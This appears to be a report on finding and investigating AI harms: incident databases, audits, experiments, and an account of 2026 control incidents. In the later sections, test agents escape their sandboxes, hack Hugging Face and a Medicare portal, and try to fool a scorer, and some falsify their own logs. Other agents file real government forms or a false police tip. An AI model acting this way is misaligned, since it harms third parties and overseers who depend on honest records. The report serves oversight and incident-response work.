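The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near harms. The database's highest incident number was 1828 in mid-November 2026, though the actual count may be slightly lower because editors merge duplicates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* at around the same time. Much of the tenfold difference comes from their different rules for what to include.

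Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* gives editors five questions to ask about each submission.

1. Did a specific event take place?
2. Was an identifiable AI system involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm, so that the same harm would probably not have happened without it?
4. Did someone suffer harm, or come close to it?
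5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Editors record what the sources allege and do not rule on who was at fault. They count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. For example, a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot qualifies, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually does not. This rule keeps the archive manageable, but it leaves out many near-misses that would show engineers how often a safeguard is all that prevents an injury.

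The OECD uses software to sort news reports about AI. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and around 30, so the monitor's rate of growth is unclear.

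The hazard category is broad. Entries for 10 November 2026 include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres. The AI Incident Database excludes forecasts and stories in which AI is only the business background. Some of the software's decisions are also odd. It labelled the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs an incident, on the grounds that the cuts violated labour rights. It labelled a warning from the Hyderabad police a hazard because no harm had occurred, although its own summary mentions significant financial fraud.

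Neither total measures how often AI harms people. One record in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Another covers scammers who used a fake picture of a Florida couple's missing puppy to try to make the couple pay a vet's fee.

The totals also depend on what editors have time to look for. The February edition of Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database gained 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, and the August edition (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 in the three months to July. Part of the later figure comes from Kosovo, where Atherton worked back through local news after reports of manipulated media around an election. Kosovo has under two million people but accounts for 14 of the 25 records on political influence in the August edition, so those records are not a reliable guide to how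 political deepfakes are distributed across countries.

Long-run growth in the number of incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. AI may have become more harmful, more people may have used it, or more journalists may have written about it. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language news, and to miss harms inside private organisations.

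The OECD is trying to reduce its dependence on journalists. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework, a set of fields for describing an incident, such as the country, the industry and the people affected. The monitor already fills in some of these fields from news articles. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly in the same format, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources would add cases that no newspaper covered, as would the mandatory reports to governments discussed in a later section.

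### Estimating what the databases miss

Anyone with two lists of the same kind of event can estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists count fish this way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose one database lists 120 incidents in a year, another lists 90, and 30 appear in both. The larger database then contains a third of the smaller one's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is 120 ÷ ⅓ = 360. The two databases together contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different incidents, so half of the estimated 360 are in neither. In general, if the databases list n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

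The estimate is right only if being in one list makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. This assumption fails when two databases draw on the same press coverage, because both will probably include a story that dozens of newspapers carry and may both miss a paragraph in a local paper. The table shows a hypothetical case that would produce exactly the same two lists.

| Press coverage | Actual incidents | In the larger database | In the smaller database | In both |
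|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Slight | 500 | 60 | 50 | 6 |
| Total | 600 | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The true total is 600 incidents, but the formula still gives 360. Widely covered incidents make up most of the overlap, which makes the databases look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers, 60 × 40 / 24 = 100 and 60 × 50 / 6 = 500. Researchers can therefore reduce the error if they group incidents by how much coverage they received. They cannot correct for incidents that no journalist covered, since these had no chance of appearing in either database.

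In the worst case, one list is a copy of part of the other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database. If someone used 90 incidents from such a tracker as the smaller list, all 90 would also be in the larger one. The estimate would be 120 × 90 / 90 = 120, as if no incidents were missing from the larger list.

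Poor matching causes the opposite error. If staff overlooked 10 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 120 × 90 / 20 = 540. This is a risk with the OECD's monitor, which collects articles on an event for only four days and may treat later ones as a separate event. The lists must also use the same definition of an incident, so anyone comparing the two databases would have to remove the OECD's hazards first. It would be better to compare either database with a list that does not come from the press, such as hospital records or complaints to a consumer agency.

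### Complaints and donated conversations

Complaints can reveal a harm before journalists hear of it, but only if the victims know that something went wrong. Atherton lists a case from July 2026 in which the chat service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, after its automated moderation misjudged harmless images. People who lose their accounts notice at once and have good reason to complain, but job applicants may not know that a model has unfairly marked them down.

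Complaints also go to many places. When an altered video showed a Slovenian surgeon promoting a supposed cure for parasites, the country's Medical Chamber notified the market and health inspectorate, the medicines agency and the police, according to its notice in the AI Incident Database. All three have good reason to record a fraud or an illegal medicine, but not necessarily the use of AI.

Even an expert victim may not know which model caused the harm, and a person who loses money to a cloned voice has much less evidence. In late October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, while the company Trajectory Labs was running safety tests on them. Trajectory identified the agents as publicly available models. Epoch published its own account in November but did not name the models or their developers, because it had not independently verified which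 were involved.

Users can also give researchers copies of their conversations, which are more reliable than memories of what a chatbot said. WildChat, the public collection that Karne used to test monitors, came from people who got free use of a chatbot in return for sharing their chats. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe the efforts so far to save conversations as isolated and time-limited.

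People who donate their conversations are unlikely to be typical users. Someone who confides in a chatbot about an affair or a crime will probably not hand over the transcript. The other people mentioned in a donated transcript have not agreed to share anything. Donations are also poorly suited to finding rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000 each year and 1,000 typical users donate a full year of conversations, there is a 37% chance that none of them experienced it. For more common problems, researchers could learn a lot by also sending donors a questionnaire every few months and comparing what a model told someone in March with how that person was doing in June.

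### Surveys and repeated audits

Surveys can reach people who would never complain or donate data, including people who do not use AI. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections. In the week before the 2024 UK election, 13% of eligible voters used one for this purpose.

Usage data seem to conflict with the survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Both figures can be right, because the survey counts people and the analysis counts conversations. If every user had 200 conversations in a year, one of them about an election,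 a survey would find that 100% of users had asked about elections, but only 0.5% of conversations would be about them. The survey is the better guide to how many voters a biased answer could reach, and the usage data to how often.

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember. Someone who reads an AI-written summary above their search results, for example, may not think of that as using AI. Surveys also cannot establish what a chatbot told people. Audits are designed to find that out. An auditor asks a model the same questions many times and analyses the answers, which does not require inside access.

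Metaxa and Engler want such audits of political answers to run every day or week for years. Their proposal, which the think tank Carnegie published in August 2026, gives four reasons why a single audit is not enough. Companies change their models, sometimes without announcing it. Most answers disappear, so nobody can check what answers ChatGPT gave voters last month. A model is usually part of a larger product with filters that also affect the answer. And many chatbots now store information about their users, so two people may get different answers to the same question.

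Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, asks models about hundreds of topics each week. Its early results suggest that GPT-4.1 began refusing more questions related to Israel in August 2025. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more questions about abortion, then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler think such changes may reflect company policy, but acknowledge that the data cannot prove it.

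A sudden change in a model's answers could also be due to chance. Answers to the same prompt vary, so Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, but this is still a small sample. If a model refuses a question 30% of the time, 20 repeats will give a figure between 20% and 40% only about four times in five. A project that checks 300 topics each week would also raise about 15 false alarms a week if it flagged every change large enough that chance would produce it only one time in 20. Auditors should therefore test a sudden change with fresh prompts on the same subject before drawing conclusions from it.

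The cost of querying models grows quickly, since asking five models about each of 300 topics 20 times a week takes 30,000 queries a week, or nearly 1.6 million a year, in a single language. Metaxa and Engler ask companies to make research use cheaper, and foundations and universities to build shared systems. They would also like the US National Science Foundation to fund the work under a future administration. There is a strong case for starting early, because researchers won't be able to collect this year's answers next year.

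### An experiment on covert persuasion

An audit can find a slanted answer but can't show whether it changes anybody's mind. To test this, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
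- The covert group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The open group used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The table gives the effects with their 95% confidence intervals. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's opinions vary.

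| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Covert persuasion did poorly partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers tried to create more chances after five weeks by adding an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's app.

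The argument also had little effect on the people who saw it. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who received it because of their group, which is a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. A covert mention came in the middle of a discussion of something else and was typically 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation.

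Most earlier experiments paid people to argue about politics with a chatbot, so they measured how persuasive a chatbot is once such an argument begins. Velez and colleagues also measured how often these arguments begin, which makes their study a much better guide to harm in ordinary use. It is still an imperfect guide, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, told them that they might encounter persuasive material, and tested only one policy, about which few people have firm views. A determined company could also train a model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it to be, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election.

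Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, though they used it about as much as the control group did. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside audits could detect covert persuasion, since it has to appear in the chatbot's replies. The auditors would need accounts with different political histories. This chatbot argued against each user's position on basic income, so an auditor using only blank accounts might find no consistent slant.

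### A laboratory trial with novices

Developers worry that models could help untrained people make biological weapons, but most tests of this consist of questions put to a model on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers could not have held the first group back.

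Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but this is limited evidence of safety. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that about 40% would succeed with models and 19% without. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

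Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of its members grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

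The trial isolates the models' effect on practical skill, which no database or usage log could do. It cannot show how many people want to misuse the models or how far such people would get. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they used models that are now well over a year old, and a determined group might have more skill and time. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A developer should not relax its safeguards for a 2026 model because of this result, but could repeat the trial with newer models. The repeat would need more participants or easier tasks, so that enough people succeed for a difference to show.

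### Open-weight models and agent tools

Developers cannot monitor open-weight models that other people run, so almost all evidence of harm from these models comes from outside sources, apart from whatever a cloud host records. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models could power a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from one device to the next. Such an attack would leave traces on the victims' computers but none with the developer.

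Incident databases include harms that may come from open-weight models, but the source is often unclear because many records describe a fake image or voice without identifying the program that made it. Editors of the AI Incident Database use a general label for developers of generative AI when they do not know the company. Counts of incidents by developer are therefore biased towards companies whose products are easy to recognise.

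Open-weight models are easier to audit in one respect, because a published version never changes. Researchers can download it years later and test what it would have told a voter or a criminal at the time. But they still need outside evidence to learn how people used and modified it.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a memo they wrote in October for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University. The memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models that take a great deal of money and computing power to train. They consider training cost and computing power a poor guide to the risk from agents, which depends more on how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has. A small open-weight model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a large one that only answers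 questions.

For open-weight models, Matias and Zhang want incident reports from the whole supply chain, not just from the developer. A hosting company might notice a sudden burst of traffic, a software firm might know it had removed a safeguard, and a customer might find money missing. Their memo also calls for common standards for reports, cheaper ways to file them and strict rules on conflicts of interest, because some companies covered by the law have an incentive not to report. But a criminal who runs a model at home will not report anything, so wider reporting would mainly help with accidents and with misuse of legitimate services.

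Researchers can study agent tools from public data, without relying on anyone's reports. An agent tool is software that lets a model do something outside the conversation, such as open a web page or make a payment. Many programmers publish their tools for others to download, so researchers can collect them, work out what each one does and track its downloads. The UK's AI Security Institute studied 177,000 of these tools. Matias and Zhang, who cite the study, report that by early 2026 half of the downloaded tools were for use in unconstrained environments, and that most of these could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many supported finance and business operations.

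The method works equally well for tools that people use with open-weight models. But it misses private tools, and download counts do not measure use. One bank could download a payment tool once and run it a million times, while a thousand hobbyists might download it and never open it. The figures also measure what agents are equipped to do, not whether they have done harm, so they would be most useful as an early warning. If downloads of payment tools tripled in six months, for example, a financial regulator could ask banks how many of their disputed payments involved an agent.

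### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers need an account to test a model that only its developer runs, and a test for dangerous behaviour can look exactly like misuse. The company may close the account, and a researcher who has broken its terms of use may fear a lawsuit. Metaxa and Engler note that some social media companies have used legal action to discourage research in the public interest, and they want legislators to protect people who audit AI.

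Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader solution in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing from the way that software companies handle security holes. Their plan has three parts:

- Researchers would report flaws in a standard form that identifies the model and version, explains how to reproduce the problem and describes the harm it could do.
- Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept reports on a wide range of flaws, with a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith.
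- Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company that might have the same flaw.

Sharing reports matters because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. If a researcher tells only one company, that company may fix the problem while its competitors' models remain vulnerable. The safe harbour in this plan protects researchers, whereas some laws protect companies that report their own incidents.

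Companies have adopted parts of this system unevenly. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Seven of these concern monitoring after release. They ask whether a company:

- pays outsiders for finding flaws in the model (a bug bounty);
- explains how to report a flaw;
- discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers;
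- discloses major security incidents;
- discloses incidents of misuse;
- coordinates with governments on evaluation after release;
- gives users a way to send feedback, and summarises what they say.

OpenAI earned the point for its bug bounty. Anthropic did not, although it disclosed enough to earn almost every other point that OpenAI did. Anthropic has since invited in outside evaluators, who have far better access, but this does not help a researcher who finds a flaw using an ordinary account. Companies also earn points more for disclosure than for good policy. As worded, the question on legal action is about whether a company has made its policy public, so earning that point does not necessarily mean the company has promised not to sue.

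The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the index introduced new questions and scored several companies for the first time, but companies scored in both years also did worse. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Wan and colleagues found that how people use models after release, and with what effects, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. This is the information that outsiders need most to decide where to look for harm.

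Companies have some sound reasons for limiting access. Stein and Dunlop cite privacy and business competition. Under a safe harbour, a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, and publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it helps attackers. Metaxa and Engler suggest a less respectable motive, that data given to researchers may lead to public criticism. Wan and colleagues found that the large developers score near the middle of the index, and suspect that they want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

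Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but a company could still publish summary figures without exposing any user or helping any attacker. It could report how many flaw reports it received in a year, how many it confirmed, how long it took to fix the flaws, and how many researchers' accounts it suspended by mistake.

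## Responding to an incident and investigating it

Once a harm is found, someone has to stop it, warn the people it affects and work out why it happened. Developers had to do this several times in 2026, after agents they were testing acted on real organisations without being told to. In October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity, published voluntary guidance on how to respond, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers of such agents may also find it useful.

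| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

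The guidance covers control incidents and near-misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If an agent deletes files because a criminal hid a command in a web page, the agencies treat the deletion as instructed.

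The source of a control incident is an AI system, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. Control incidents can be cybersecurity incidents too, in which the target is a computer system or its data, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent that makes a payment without permission, or writes to strangers, has also caused a control incident, even if it hacked nothing.

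### The response in order

The agencies intend the practices in the guidance to apply throughout an incident, even though "Report" is the last stage. A team that followed the stages in order would warn the victim only after repairing its own systems. It is safer to warn the victim much earlier.

1. **Recognise the incident.** The guidance asks developers to decide beforehand which signs count and how to score their severity, and to open a channel for reports from outsiders. The NSA (2026) gives three signs to look for: agents contacting systems they should not, moving sensitive data, and exploiting weaknesses to gain access.
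2. **Stop the harm.** Someone on duty needs the authority to end a test before anyone has proved what is going on.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff should copy logs, messages and affected machines before they rebuild anything. This can conflict with stopping the harm, because switching off a machine may erase what was in its memory, so a team should rehearse the two together.
4. **Warn those affected.** The first notice can be short and incomplete. Governments may need one too.
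5. **Reconstruct events.** Investigators put the developer's records and the victim's into a single timeline.
6. **Find the causes.** They need to explain why the agent acted as it did, why the controls failed, and why staff did not step in sooner.
7. **Fix the causes.** Closing the particular gap that the agent used is seldom enough.
8. **Verify the fix before resuming.** The team should try to make the incident happen again where it can do no damage.

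Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that under the guidance, executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once staff have told them the risks. Developers should also not rely solely on other AI systems to monitor their agents. Chris Painter, who heads the evaluator METR, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on such systems because there is too much data for people to read.

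Most of these steps also apply to incidents that don't involve an agent. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example finds that its model has been leaving changed medicines out of patients' take-home instructions. Doctors should take over writing the instructions that day, and the hospital should keep the faulty drafts and a record of the model version. Staff should call the patients without waiting to learn why the model failed, because some may be taking the wrong dose.

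### Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What happened, and who knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
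| 26 June | Agents took administrator control of an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken it over. They shut it down and kept its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
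| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI received an alert about its own systems and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published separate reports |

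By the federal definition, OpenAI had a control incident on 26 June, two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face. Its staff saw signs of trouble the next day but did not treat them as a reason to stop. OpenAI accepts with hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The response on 5 July was better but incomplete. The staff preserved evidence, fixed the software weakness that the agents had used and told the company whose software contained it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. They also had not found out what the agents were trying to do. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

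Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and agents gained further control of OpenAI's own systems in the meantime. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A developer can't switch off a model quickly unless it knows everywhere the model is running.

Neither company could see the whole incident alone. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files it had preserved. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and its own inquiry had turned up an address belonging to OpenAI. Once the companies shared their findings, they matched the evidence in less than a day. If OpenAI had told likely targets about its trouble in early July, Hugging Face might have known where to look from the start.

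OpenAI has since promised a protocol that sets severity levels for triggering a response, lists the teams that must take part, and makes clear who can decide to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Any indicator of harm needs an owner and a threshold for action, and this protocol would provide both. The on-call staff on 27 June would have found it easier to stop the test if a rule had required it.

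### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and tests. In mid-August it discovered that on 18 June an agent had broken into Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the agent was researching public spending on medicines. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government found the agent had opened both public and non-public files.

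OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and about four weeks after discovering it. It sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on The Guardian and other reports, describes what happened next. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September, but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. In the meantime, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman, who Marles said did not mention the breach. The public learned of it about two days after the agency's first questions.

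Australian officials therefore took 12 days to ask OpenAI their first question, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays and worry in the emails and texts they exchanged. A phone call to the Signals Directorate would probably have avoided most of this. The email reached people whose job was to answer the public, and they had to work out for themselves how serious it was.

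OpenAI apologised, saying it had meant to give the agencies a detailed explanation once its investigation was complete, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A victim that knows which system was involved, on what date, what the agent seems to have done and whom to call can close the security gap, look for copied files and save its own logs before they expire. OpenAI's wish to be accurate is understandable, since first impressions of an incident are often wrong, but it had most or all of those facts in August.

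### Other cases, and how long each took

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. When an outside laboratory runs a test, the laboratory, the developer and the victims may each assume that one of the others will give the warning, so the testing contract should state who must give it.

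In two cases, Anthropic models sent material to real authorities without breaking into any system. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that a model under test was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it in October. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company found it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

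| Case | From event to detection by the developer | From detection to notice to the victim | Notice to government | From event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office; date unclear | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | About two months | About four weeks | Same as the victim | About 14 weeks |
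| Google's Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months |
| Anthropic's visa applications | Unclear | Unclear | Same as the victim | Four to five months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's false police tip | About two months | Two weeks at most | Same as the victim | About three months |

The delays have different remedies. In Philadelphia, nearly all the time passed before Anthropic noticed anything, so better monitoring might have helped, but a deadline for giving notice would have made little difference. In Australia, a deadline that began at detection could have saved up to four weeks, but not the two months before detection. The next section covers whether the law required a report in each case.

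These figures probably make the industry look better than it is, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has found. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because another incident had led it to search old records. Developers could run such searches on a schedule and repeat them whenever an incident anywhere reveals a new kind of behaviour to look for.

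### What victims can expect

The federal guidance sets out how developers should behave but gives victims very little. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticizes it for leaving them dangerously exposed, and the criticism is largely fair. One of the ten practices concerns affected parties, and another is for developers to set up a channel for their reports. The guidance is voluntary, so a victim cannot use it to demand the agent's logs or even a prompt reply.

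Agencies cannot make law by publishing advice, so the guidance could hardly have created rights. But the agencies could have written a second document for the organisations that agents break into. SANS, a security training organisation, has a self-check that covers some of this. A company can use it to check whether its response plan addresses a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company then owes its own customers. The self-check also covers what the company would do if its AI provider's model refused to examine files from the attack. Such files can look like an attempt at misuse, so a defender who relies on one provider could lose an important tool during an emergency.

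Victims are unlikely to be compensated. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law on hacking requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. A victim may not even learn that it was affected. In its report, OpenAI identifies a further organisation, whose customer's account the agents used, only as "Organization 1". OpenAI may have told that organisation privately, but others with similar accounts can't tell whether they should check their own.

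### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders study what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

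They read messages from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

The amount of data affected what the investigators found. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this set, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen only because the agent had used the main message board. The investigators then realised that a label they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They would have missed this if the inquiry had ended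 after two days, as first planned.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the investigation found far more attackers than the one or two people had assumed. Around 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. Many had a task that a fault in the test made impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

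The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that went to Hugging Face to find or steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because a company that thinks its agents were after the answers might just store them more securely, which would do little about agents trying to deceive whoever marks their work.

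Some agents also tampered with the evidence. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. The falsifications that the investigators found were obvious tests, meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. But Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that they missed subtler changes. Investigators therefore need a copy of the log that the agents cannot reach. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs.

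The investigators had to rely on AI for most of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. The model once overlooked a large amount of data, once invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be a simple check.

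OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement left out:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
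- how training had produced the behaviour;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the agents had got into its systems;
- how OpenAI investigated the incident, and what it planned to fix.

The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Because of these limits, it explains in detail what the agents did, but not why people at OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June or restarted it on 7 July. OpenAI's own report does not fully explain this either. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the decisions to continue and restart the test.

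OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

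### Company, guest or public investigator

A company's own inquiry is the fastest and has the fullest access. OpenAI could stop a test, search its servers and question its staff on the day of the alert. It also hired CrowdStrike, an established security firm, to check its main findings. But CrowdStrike worked in support of OpenAI's lawyers, which in the United States can keep findings confidential, and OpenAI decided what to publish.

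| | Company's own inquiry | Invited investigator | Statutory investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The company | Both, by agreement | The investigator, within its legal powers |
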